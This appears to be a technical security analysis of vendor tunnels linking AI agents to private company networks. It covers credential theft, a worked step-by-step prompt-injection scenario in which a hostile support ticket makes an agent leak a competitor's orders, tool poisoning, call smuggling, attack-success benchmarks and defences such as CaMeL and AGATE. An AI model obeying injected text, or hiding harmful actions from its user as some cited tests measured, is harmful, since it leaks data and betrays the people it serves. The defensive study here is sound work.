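An attacker needs two secrets, but customers often keep both in the same place. Anthropic documents two deployment methods, one using Docker Compose and the other using the Kubernetes container system. With Docker Compose, a single folder holds the tunnel token, the CA's key and the proxy's key. With Kubernetes, the setup program stores the credentials in a single Kubernetes Secret. Someone who copies the folder or the Secret has all the credentials they need. Anthropic suggests that Docker Compose users move the token and the CA's key to secure storage. That would reduce how long some thieves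 could use what they stole, but the proxy needs its own key to run and the connector needs the token, so an intruder with full control of the machine could still take the key and the token.

The manufacturer could look for this theft by comparing its proxy's log with the agent's session transcripts. If a transcript contains an answer to an order lookup but the log has no entry for it, the lookup must have gone somewhere else.

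### Theft of the polling API key

OpenAI's design has no equivalent of the inner session, so a thief could need only one secret to do what takes two in Anthropic's. OpenAI says in the release notes for version 0.0.14 of its client that identical copies with the same tunnel ID and API key can each handle requests independently. It describes no default check on where a copy runs. A thief could therefore probably download the public client, start it elsewhere, and receive some of the manufacturer's calls in readable form, along with any access tokens. The thief could also post false answers.

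The thief would also need the tunnel ID. It has 32 hexadecimal characters, too many to guess if OpenAI generates them at random, but it is usually stored in the same configuration as the key. A client certificate would be a real obstacle if the customer requires one and keeps its private key where software cannot copy it. A certificate file in the same folder as the API key would add very little protection.

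This theft might be hard to notice. OpenAI doesn't include polling or individual tunnel requests in the app events it provides to ChatGPT customers for compliance. Each running client sends OpenAI its own instance ID, so OpenAI could probably tell that an extra client had appeared, but the manufacturer's client would show only its own ID.

A stolen API key can also let a thief send calls into the network. A developer who uses OpenAI's models through the API can specify a tunnel by its ID. OpenAI asks for approval of each call by default, but the developer can turn that off. A thief with a suitable key could ask a model to look up every order and return the results. OpenAI's setup instructions recommend a restricted key for the tunnel client, and such a key may not allow this. If the manufacturer reuses a general-purpose key for the client, its theft could expose both the calls and the database.

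A stolen ordinary API key poses a similar risk to Anthropic's customers, even though it isn't one of the tunnel's own credentials. Developers can use a key for the workspace that owns the tunnel to give Claude the address of a private tool server. A thief with that key could do the same. The tunnel's hostnames accept connections only from Claude, but this would not stop the thief, because Claude would make the connection. The thief would also need an access token if the tool server requires one. A key from an unrelated account would not work, because Anthropic refuses calls to another organisation's tunnel before they reach the customer's network.

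### Theft of an administrator's account

Someone who takes over an Anthropic administrator's account may be able to impersonate the proxy without stealing anything from the manufacturer's machines. Anthropic's Tunnels API, the interface for managing tunnels, can reveal the tunnel token and register new CA certificates, so the attacker could read the token, generate a CA and register it. A tunnel can have two active CAs, so the attacker's could be added alongside the real one without interrupting service. Anthropic documents each of these functions but does not describe the attack.

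A stolen Tunnels API key could give similar power. On the Claude Enterprise plan, the setup program needs the key only while it creates the tunnel or replaces the token, and Anthropic tells customers to revoke it immediately afterwards. The Kubernetes installer keeps a copy in its release history, and Kubernetes does not encrypt stored secrets by default, so a key that the customer forgets to revoke could remain readable for months. On Anthropic's developer platform, the setup program can instead obtain short-lived credentials through the customer's identity provider. This avoids a long-lived key, but the tunnel's security then depends on the identity provider too.

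At OpenAI, people with permission to manage tunnels can create, edit and delete them, and choose which OpenAI organisations and ChatGPT workspaces may use each one. An attacker who hijacked such an account could open tunnel B to a workspace whose members should not see customer data. Adding the attacker's own organisation would probably be harder, because OpenAI requires a manual review when it cannot automatically verify the link between an organisation and a workspace.

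OpenAI's audit log records when someone creates, updates or deletes a tunnel, so the manufacturer has a better chance of noticing this attack than of noticing an extra polling client. A thief who only wanted to stop the support desk could delete the tunnel. If the tunnel were Anthropic's, the thief could archive it, which nobody can undo.

### How much of the network becomes reachable

A tunnel to an agent's vendor gives access to less of a private network than most other ways of connecting to it. The tunnel client passes calls only to destinations the customer has configured, and a thief who can send calls through it cannot add destinations from the vendor's side.

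Other outbound-only tunnels can be more exposed. Microsoft's developer tunnels, for example, need no incoming connections, but they give a web service on the developer's machine its own internet address. Anyone the tunnel's access settings allow can then connect to the service through Microsoft.

A private cloud link connects the agent to resources inside a customer's cloud network without giving those resources public addresses. In Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking*, the customer sets aside part of its virtual network for the agent service. A proxy there handles all tool calls and reaches databases and storage through private endpoints, which are internal addresses for particular resources. Agents that customers build run on small virtual machines with their own network connections, and their traffic other than tool calls doesn't pass through the proxy.

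| Link | Who can try to use it | What they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Anyone on the internet | The published server |
| Tunnel with a public web address | Anyone with the address, subject to access settings | The forwarded service |
| Tunnel to an agent's vendor | The vendor, acting for accounts with access | The configured tool servers and web interfaces |
| VPN or network peering | Machines at the other end | Every machine and port that the firewall rules allow |
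| Private cloud link | Agent software inside the customer's cloud network | Configured resources, and for some agents anything else that the network's rules allow |

If the manufacturer used a VPN with loose rules, an intruder at the vendor could look for printers, file servers and pump test equipment. Through tunnel B, the same intruder could contact only the customer database's tool server and the contract summariser. A VPN with strict firewall rules could limit access almost as tightly, but someone would have to write those rules and keep them current. The private cloud link suits companies whose data is already in that provider's cloud, but the manufacturer would need another connection from its machine room to that cloud.

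These comparisons count machines, not the data they expose. A tunnel to a single tool server can expose the whole customer database if the server has a function that runs any query, while a public endpoint with one harmless function may expose less. The tunnel client also runs on a machine that can reach at least one private server, and often many more. If an attacker took control of the client through a software flaw, they could reach any server that machine can reach, including ones the customer had not configured as destinations.

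### Disclosed flaws in tunnel software

The security fixes that OpenAI and Cloudflare have published for their tunnel programs mostly concern surrounding features and bundled libraries, not the tunnel protocols.

OpenAI released version 0.0.10 of its client on 2 July 2026. Version 0.0.11 restricted the client's certificates to the server they were meant for and removed sensitive details of web addresses from its logs. Version 0.0.14 forwards headers only to the configured tool server and refuses redirects to a different one. Before that change, a malicious tool server might have been able to redirect the client and collect an access token at another address. OpenAI calls the change hardening and does not report an attack. The same release removes certain secrets from the archives customers create for technical support. Customers who shared an archive from an older version may want to replace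 any credentials the client was adding to its requests.

A Cloudflare tunnel can apply different access rules to different paths on a website, and an unusual spelling of a path could presumably have avoided the stricter rule. In versions 2026.10.0 and 2026.11.0, Cloudflare changed its connector so that it can convert paths to a standard form before applying the rules, but Cloudflare will not turn this on by default until releases from 8 February 2027. Anthropic's tunnels are unlikely to depend on the fix, because the connector handles only encrypted calls and cannot read the paths inside them.

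Another flaw, CVE-2025-68151, affected CoreDNS, a program that Cloudflare's connector included for looking up internet names. Snyk's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling Affecting cloudflared package* (2026) classifies it as a failure to limit resource use, which can let an attacker overload a program. The software supplier Chainguard fixed its package in version 2026.2.0-r0. Cloudflare separately removed the connector's DNS proxy command from new releases starting on 2 February 2026. Anthropic's published Docker configuration does not use that command. An openSUSE advisory for connector version 2026.5.2, carried by LinuxSecurity, refers to several other flaws, including CVE-2024-45337 and CVE-2025-22869.

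An older flaw, CVE-2023-1314, affected the connector's installer on 32-bit Windows but not the connector itself. Cloudflare fixed it in version 2023.3.1 by changing the default installation folder.

Customers may not receive such fixes automatically. Anthropic's Docker configuration turns off the connector's automatic updates and pins both programs to exact versions, so a flawed version keeps running until someone at the manufacturer selects a newer one.

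## How text the agent reads can misuse its access

A tunnel's keys and certificates verify who sent a request, but not the reason it was sent. If a stranger uses a support ticket to get the agent to look up another company's orders, the request still comes from the vendor over an encrypted connection, so the tunnel client delivers it like any other.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model reads its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The harness can mark where a ticket begins and ends, and the vendor can train the model to treat the marked text as information rather than instructions. But the model still has to make that distinction itself, and an attacker can write text that it misjudges.

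### From a support ticket to a leak

Suppose an outsider wants to know what a competitor buys from the manufacturer.

1. The outsider fills in the public form. The ticket describes a leaking pump and then adds a note, worded like a support procedure, that the reply should include the competitor's recent orders for comparison.
2. A support employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's tickets. The agent fetches them through tunnel A, and the outsider's text enters its context.
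3. The model had planned to check the parts catalogue and write an answer. It now adds an order lookup.
4. The harness sends the lookup through tunnel B. The credentials are valid, and the lookup is one of the functions that the manufacturer published.
5. The competitor's orders come back into the agent's context.
6. The agent calls the ticketing system's reply function through tunnel A, and the system emails the orders to the address on the ticket.

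The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The manufacturer's logs would show a routine lookup and a routine reply. The employee might see only a message that the agent had answered the ticket.

The leak needs several conditions to hold at once, and the manufacturer can attack any of them.

| Condition | How to remove it | What that costs |
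|---|---|---|
| The outsider's text reaches the model | Pass on only fixed fields, such as a serial number and a fault code | The agent can't read the customer's own description |
| The model follows the text | Use a more resistant model and screen tickets for instructions | Some attacks still get through |
| The same session can read customer data | Handle public tickets in sessions without tunnel B | Staff need a second session to look up orders |
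| The lookup accepts any customer's name | Return only the orders of the customer who filed the ticket | Someone has to verify who filed it |
| The session can send data to the outsider | Hold replies until an employee approves them, and block other routes out | Slower answers |

Removing any one of these would stop this leak, though not every attack. Even if the agent couldn't send data out, a hostile ticket could still get it to cancel an order. Separate sessions help only if nothing passes between them, and an agent's stored memory can carry text from one to the next.

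The ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. VentureBeat reported that the security firm PromptArmor had demonstrated an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A planted file made the agent leak private files from the user's computer through a domain that its network rules allowed. A list of approved domains therefore gives little protection if an outsider can collect data sent to one of them.

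*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) recreated another published flaw, CVE-2025-55284, using invented data and a harmless stand-in for the real tool. A maintenance guide told the agent to read a "checksum" from a file and put it into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of names. Whoever controls the domain can read such a record. The agents followed the guide on both platforms tested. Four other attacks that moved data recognisable as credentials failed on both, which suggests that models guard data better when it looks secret. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

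### Documents, tool results and tool descriptions

Contracts, web pages and source code comments can carry instructions, just as tickets can. The agent that tests the pump software might read a hostile comment in an open-source library during a session in which it can run commands on the engineer's workstation.

Agents find it harder to distrust tool results because they asked for them, but those results can contain text written by other people. An entry in the parts catalogue may include text from the part's maker. A thief who poses as the manufacturer's proxy could put instructions in an answer, and a local model summarising a contract could repeat instructions written in it.

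Hostile text can succeed without looking like an order. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks whose purpose was stated fairly openly with attacks disguised as routine work. The open attacks succeeded in 12 of 46 runs and the disguised ones in 23 of 52, although the two groups used different scenarios and scoring. In another test, a file of past events contained a forged record of the user's approval, and agents on both platforms tried to copy it into their stored history. An agent in a later session could mistake that record for real permission.

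Tool poisoning puts the hostile text in a tool's description, which the model reads before making any calls. Suppose the supplier of the parts-catalogue server writes in a tool's description that every search should include the customer's name and recent orders. The agent would fetch the orders through tunnel B and pass them to the supplier's program as an ordinary argument. The attack might work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because a description in its context can affect how it uses other tools.

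An administrator who reads the server's function descriptions before connecting it approves only the text as it stands that day. The server sends its list of functions while the agent is running, so the supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can send a different list later. The manufacturer could have a gateway store a digest of each approved description and withhold any function whose description changes. Pinning the server's software image is weaker, since the program might download its descriptions from elsewhere. Neither measure helps if the original text was hostile and the administrator missed it.

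### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan organised a competition as a large public test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final message. Participants knew more than the outsider with the ticket form would, because they saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause.

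Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic lists results only for models that the competition participants had not targeted, since attackers tailor their text to the model they are attacking.

Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each one against newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red.

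| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 in total | 0.5% of attempts |
| Competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 19,600 in total | 8.5% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, then 15 | 0.1%, then 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 1, then 15 | 0.4%, then 4.8% |
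| Gray Swan benchmark | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% |
| Shade, coding only (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade, coding only | Claude Sonnet 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.3% of attempts, 7 of 40 scenarios |
| GPT-Red, hostile text in outside content (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | 0.21% |

The Claude models in the table ran with extended thinking and without Anthropic's injection detectors, except in the competition, where Opus 4.5 ran without thinking.

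Fable 5.1 has both the lowest and the highest attack success rates in the table. Attacks reused from other models almost never worked on it, but an attacker that had practised on the same scenarios succeeded in about one of every eleven attempts. The outsider with the ticket form can't practise privately against the manufacturer's agent, but can send many tickets and learn from the replies.

Results also vary by task, but the most vulnerable task differs between tests. In the competition, agents using tools fell for 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a screen and 2.51% for coding agents. On the later benchmark, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack on tool use, the setting closest to the support desk, even when the attacker had 15 tries. Most of its failures occurred when it was operating a screen. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood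 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

The most encouraging result is for Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. It also gave the model's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September that rate was 4.8%, on a set with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. A score measures a model's resistance to the attacks in the set, and attackers keep writing new ones.

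### Low rates and repeated attempts

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

An outsider who submits ten tickets a day for 20 days makes 200 attempts. If p = 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

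Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick in a given situation will probably resist the next. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan found in a separate test that very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. It also overestimates success in Shade's results. At 9.26% per attempt, it predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts in every scenario, but Fable 5.1 resisted every attempt in nine of the 40.

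The formula can also err in the other direction. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Someone who sends the same text to a thousand companies using the same model may fail against all of them or find a version that works on most.

### Training and detectors

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, which writes attacks that the model must resist while completing the legitimate task. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted hostile text in outside content in 96.23% of queries, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 99.79%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautioned that the GPT-5.6 figures were not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI used GPT-Red in both the training and the test, so the result is weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who work differently.

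Training requires no setup by the customer, but it only reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues found that one template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer, either. Shade was far less successful against Sonnet 5 than against the more capable Fable 5.1.

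A detector is a separate check that looks for signs of an attack. Anthropic's detectors inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and its coding agent has another that can block dangerous outgoing calls. With the tool-result detectors on, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts, but it still succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. These figures cover only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate tasks a detector interrupts. A customer who writes "ignore my last message and ship to the new address" could easily trigger a detector.

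*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) makes the standard objection that a detector provides no guarantee against the injections it misses. It proposes labeling each piece of input with its origin and building the model so that the label limits what the text can influence.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, assumes that hostile text will fool some model and tries to limit what that model can do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

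1. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the serial number in a ticket, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
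4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each call, it checks the tags against policies that a person has written.

At the manufacturer, the program might fetch the ticket, extract the customer's name, look up that customer's orders and write a reply. The outsider's text could not add a second lookup, because the planning model never reads it. But the text might get the quarantined model to return the competitor's name as the customer's, and the program would then look up the competitor's orders. A policy could stop the leak by allowing a customer's orders to go only to the email address on that customer's record.

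Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, without any such policies, on teams of agents that delegate work to one another. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

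*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policies. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attempts in one category of attack succeeded on one model. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks than without them.

The remaining attacks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues all passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked a lead agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent returned the records, which included a hostile instruction, and the lead agent pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outside address. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, passes such data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. No attack succeeded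 against it, but it lowered the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points.

Some tasks don't fit the design because their plan depends on untrusted text. In the *LLMbda* reruns, the planning model was told to read a file and follow its instructions. It wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose among them. "Do whatever this ticket asks" would cause the same problem at the support desk. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that information leaks if tags track data but not which branch the program takes. A program that sends "yes" if a customer has an overdue bill and "no" otherwise reveals the answer without copying any tagged data.

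CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions, so its guarantee does not cover a poisoned one.

Several successor defences try to keep more of the agent's usefulness. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five of these defences on 15 open-weight models, most small enough to run on a customer's hardware. It tested each defence on 13,935 attacked tasks.

| Defence | What it checks before a call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
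|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% |
| Progent | Permissions that the model wrote for the task | 676 | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | A plan of calls made before any data arrived | 435 | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a list of expected arguments | 214 | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | The program and the data policies | 20 | 24.9% |
| CapLite | Whether recipients, amounts and similar values appear in the user's request | 0 | 28.1% |

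Small models wrote poor security rules for themselves. When they used Progent, 4.85% of attacks succeeded, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Progent's developers had reported cutting the rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the same benchmark. CaMeL stayed secure but often produced nothing that would run, in up to 68% of tasks for one model.

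CapLite avoids the problem by deriving its rules from the tools' formal definitions and fixing every state-changing action before the agent reads any data. Despite its perfect score, it would probably not prevent the manufacturer's leak, because the agent can still adapt what it looks up and the wording of messages is unrestricted. The outsider is the proper recipient of the reply, so the reply could contain the competitor's orders. CapLite also relies on tool descriptions being trustworthy.

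### Tracking where data came from

AGATE, the system by Zhang and colleagues, checks the agent's calls as they leave the harness, without changing how the agent plans. It checks whether someone with authority permitted each call and whether the data in the call is allowed to go to its destination.

For the second check, AGATE splits what the agent reads into overlapping 12-character pieces and records a fingerprint of each, along with its source. When a call would cross a boundary the operator has defined, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with those fingerprints and refuses the call if a match breaks a rule. No language model takes part in the decision, so hostile text cannot persuade one to allow the call. AGATE also does not treat tool descriptions as a source of authority, and it counts rewriting one as a harm.

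Evidence that AGATE stops attacks is limited. The agent made the targeted call at least once in two of 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could block calls, and in all 12 on a platform where it could only record them. But some of the scenario instructions didn't reach the agent on the first platform, and Zhang and colleagues don't present the difference as a measure of protection. One of the two calls on that platform was harmless. In the other case, AGATE refused a request to permanently delete a mailbox, but the agent rewrote the arguments and got a deletion request through.

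The main weakness of text matching is that it can miss reworded text. If the agent changed "40 shaft seals, 12 March" to "forty seals in early spring", or translated it into another language, AGATE would probably find no match.

AGATE also interfered with harmless work, blocking at least one step in six of 11 file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly applied a rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

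*Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines similar tracking with a language model that decides ambiguous cases. Only 3.1% of decisions needed the model, which limits how often hostile text can influence the result.

The support desk would be a hard case for any tracker that matches text, because a legitimate reply about a delayed part and the leak both quote rows from the order database. To tell them apart, the rule would have to compare the customer in each row with the customer who filed the ticket. That requires labels that stay with the data, not just a record of which tool it came from.

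## Whose authority each tool call carries

When an outsider's hostile ticket gets the agent to look up a competitor's orders, the database returns them because the request uses an account with permission to read them, even though the outsider has no such account. Whether the database could block the request depends on whose account it checks, and a single tool call can involve several accounts.

### The compiler and the billing file

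Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the problem to an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

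The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

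The manufacturer's agent has the same problem. It acts for the employee who asked about the tickets, using permissions the company granted to a program. A stranger's ticket can supply the customer's name. Unlike the compiler, the agent also chooses the operation.

### Four identities behind one call

| Identity | What proves it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | A sign-in with the vendor, and an access token if the tool server requires one | The vendor and the tool server |
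| The agent | An account of its own, if the customer has created one | The tool server or the database |
| The tunnel client | An API key or tunnel token | The relay |
| The tool server | A database password or similar credential | The database |

The database needs only the last of these to return an order. A tunnel carries requests to a tool server but does not sign in to it, as Anthropic's *Authenticate to MCP servers behind a tunnel* explains. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* warns that an address allowlist identifies OpenAI's network, not a particular user or workspace.

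The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional. Under the protocol, a tool server that runs as a local program beside the client should take credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts. Those credentials usually belong to one account, so every employee's request reaches a database under that account's name.

### What the database returns to a junior clerk

Suppose the manufacturer has 3,000 customers and a junior clerk looks after 120 of them. The clerk is allowed to see orders but not prices. Sixty customers are waiting for the delayed part, including three of the clerk's. The clerk asks the agent which customers are waiting.

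| Account that the database checks | What comes back | Name in the database log |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account that can read everything | 60 customers, with prices | The tool server |
| Separate agent identity that can read open orders without prices | 60 customers, no prices | The support agent |
| Delegated authority of the clerk | 3 customers, no prices | The clerk |

A shared service account is the easiest to set up. The model might leave out the prices if instructed to, but the prices would already be in its context on the vendor's servers.

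If an agent has its own identity, the company can limit it, see what it did and disable it without affecting anyone else. *Windows 365 for Agents* (Marcussen, 2026) describes one such system, which Microsoft released as a preview in November. The agent works on a virtual PC in Microsoft's cloud and signs in as an "agent user", which has no password and no account in the company's on-premises directory. Microsoft's identity service issues a ticket that lists the agent's groups, and the company's file server compares those groups with its existing access lists. An administrator can give an agent access to a contracts folder much as they would for a new employee. But the agent has the same rights whoever is asking, so a junior clerk can get anything the agent can read.

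Delegation through OAuth gives the tool server a way to distinguish the clerk from the sales director:

1. The clerk's browser opens the company's sign-in page, and the clerk approves the agent's access to the order server.
2. The sign-in system, which OAuth calls the authorization server, issues a one-time code. The vendor exchanges the code for an access token and names the order server as the token's intended recipient.
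3. The vendor attaches the token to calls it makes for that clerk.
4. The order server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and includes the necessary scope, a named permission such as "orders:read". The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the server must also apply its own local policy.
5. The order server queries the database using a separate credential.

The order server must not forward the clerk's token to the database or any other service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this and requires each server to reject tokens meant for other servers. Otherwise, a token stolen from the parts catalogue might give access to the order database. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding tokens makes the logs misleading, because requests can appear to come from someone other than the server that sent them.

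Delegation can fail unnoticed at the last step. The scope lets the clerk read orders, but it doesn't list the clerk's 120 customers. If the order server checks the token and then queries the database through an account that can read everything, the server has to filter the rows itself. A safer design passes the clerk's identity to the database, which can apply row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may see. The server should take that identity from the verified token, because a hostile ticket can change it if the model supplies it as an argument.

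Delegation also doesn't prevent prompt injection. If the competitor is one of the clerk's 120 customers, the leak still works, and if the sales director handles the ticket, the outsider can target all 3,000. The manufacturer could therefore allow a lookup only when both the agent's identity and the employee's permit it. No employee is signed in when overnight jobs run, so an agent identity with narrow permissions suits them better than a token borrowed from whoever set up the job.

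OAuth can also create a confused deputy problem when a tool server uses one fixed client identity for all its callers at an outside service, such as a hosted ticketing system. Once an employee approves that identity, the service's cookie in their browser records the approval. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the tool server and send the employee a link. If the employee opens it, the outside service detects the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker gains access in the employee's name. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires such servers to ask for consent separately for each client before contacting the outside service.

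### Five checks between the agent and a row

**Who may use the tunnel.** OpenAI has separate permissions for managing tunnels (Manage) and using them (Use), so an administrator can maintain tunnel B without being able to connect an app to it. Running the tunnel client or selecting a tunnel for a new ChatGPT app requires Use but not Manage. The account that creates the client's key needs the same permission, and OpenAI tells customers never to run the client with an admin key. These roles apply to a whole organisation, so an engineer given Use to work with tunnel A could probably select tunnel B too.

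By default, Anthropic's proxy may connect to any of the 17,891,328 addresses in the private IPv4 ranges. The agent can still reach only the servers that have routes, because each call needs a route and each route leads to one internal server and port. The wide default matters when a route leads to the wrong machine, for example if someone tampers with the company's internal name server so that "orders" points to the payroll machine. If the proxy were allowed to connect only to the order server's address, it would refuse that connection.

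A route cannot be limited to one path. The proxy forwards the path unchanged, so an administration page on the same port as the order functions is also reachable. The sign-in system deserves particular care. When it is private, Anthropic suggests adding a route to it so that Claude can exchange codes for tokens, which makes the company's most sensitive server reachable through the same tunnel.

OpenAI's client has a built-in tool server, Harpoon, for web interfaces that don't use MCP. The customer gives each target a label, such as "parts-stock", and the agent asks for the target by that label instead of choosing an address. Harpoon also limits the methods a caller can use and the size of requests and responses. A customer could permit GET, which reads records, and leave out the methods that change or delete them.

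**Which tools are enabled.** An agent can still call a function hidden from its tool list if hostile text gives the function's name. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira that checks permissions again when a tool is called. Each request includes a key and the name of a profile, which lists the permitted tools. If the profile allows the call, the gateway adds the real credential when forwarding it, so the agent never holds the credential. Otherwise, the gateway logs the call and doesn't forward it. An administrator has to tie each key to a profile, because anyone who steals a key that isn't tied to one can use it with any profile.

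Restricting the arguments a tool accepts can slow bulk copying of data. An order lookup might accept a customer's name, part of a name, or a blank that matches everyone. If it requires one exact customer number, the same customers can still be looked up, but copying the whole database takes 3,000 calls instead of one. At a limit of 50 calls an hour, that takes 60 hours.

**What the tool server lets this user do.** The server applies the clerk's own permissions here, if it knows who the clerk is.

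As an example of tightening, suppose tunnel B originally leads to 12 functions, each of which accepts any customer, and support work needs two of them.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who can attach tunnel B to an agent | 25 | 2 |
| Internal servers with a route | 4, including an old test server | 3 |
| Addresses the proxy permits | 17,891,328 | 3 |
| Functions enabled | 12 | 2 |
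| Customers per call | Any number | 1 |
| Customers the clerk can look up | 3,000 | 120 |

Before the changes, a session working for the clerk can reach 12 × 3,000 = 36,000 combinations of function and customer. Afterwards, it can reach 2 × 120 = 240. Cutting only the list of functions would leave 6,000, and applying only the clerk's permissions would leave 1,440. The address list does not affect this count because it guards against a misdirected route. For the sales director, 6,000 combinations remain after all the changes.

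### When the gateway and the tool server read different calls

A gateway's decision is useful only if the tool server runs the call that the gateway checked. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) describes an attack called tool-call smuggling, in which the server runs a different call.

Tool calls are sent as JSON, a text format for named fields. Several programs parse each call in turn, and they can interpret it differently because the JSON standard doesn't specify how to handle every case. If a field appears twice, some parsers keep the first copy and others keep the last. Some also treat names that differ only in capitalization as the same field. An attacker can use these differences to write a call that the gateway interprets as harmless but the tool server interprets differently.

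In one test based on a benchmark of airline tasks, a compromised relay rewrote a cancellation call to contain two reservation numbers. The guard, the program that approves calls, read the user's own reservation number and approved the call. The executor, which runs approved calls, read the other number, cancelled a different customer's reservation and refunded $1,203. The audit log recorded the cancellation the guard had approved, so an investigator would find nothing wrong.

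| What Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of deployed parsers that read a repeated or disguised field name differently | 43 of 55 |
| Unusual numbers and types that only one of two official MCP kits accepted | 21 of 22 |
| Public tool definitions that led components to different arguments or verdicts | 558 of 4,693 |
| Disguised names that models copied into a text argument and that then split a guard from an executor | 82 of 84 |
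| Trials in which a malicious tool server collected the user's workstation name | 29 of 30 |

These results matter most when an intruder is at the vendor or the relay, where they can rewrite calls in transit. Such an intruder could already send hostile calls openly, but the manufacturer's gateway would check them. Smuggling the calls could get them past the gateway's limits and keep them out of its log.

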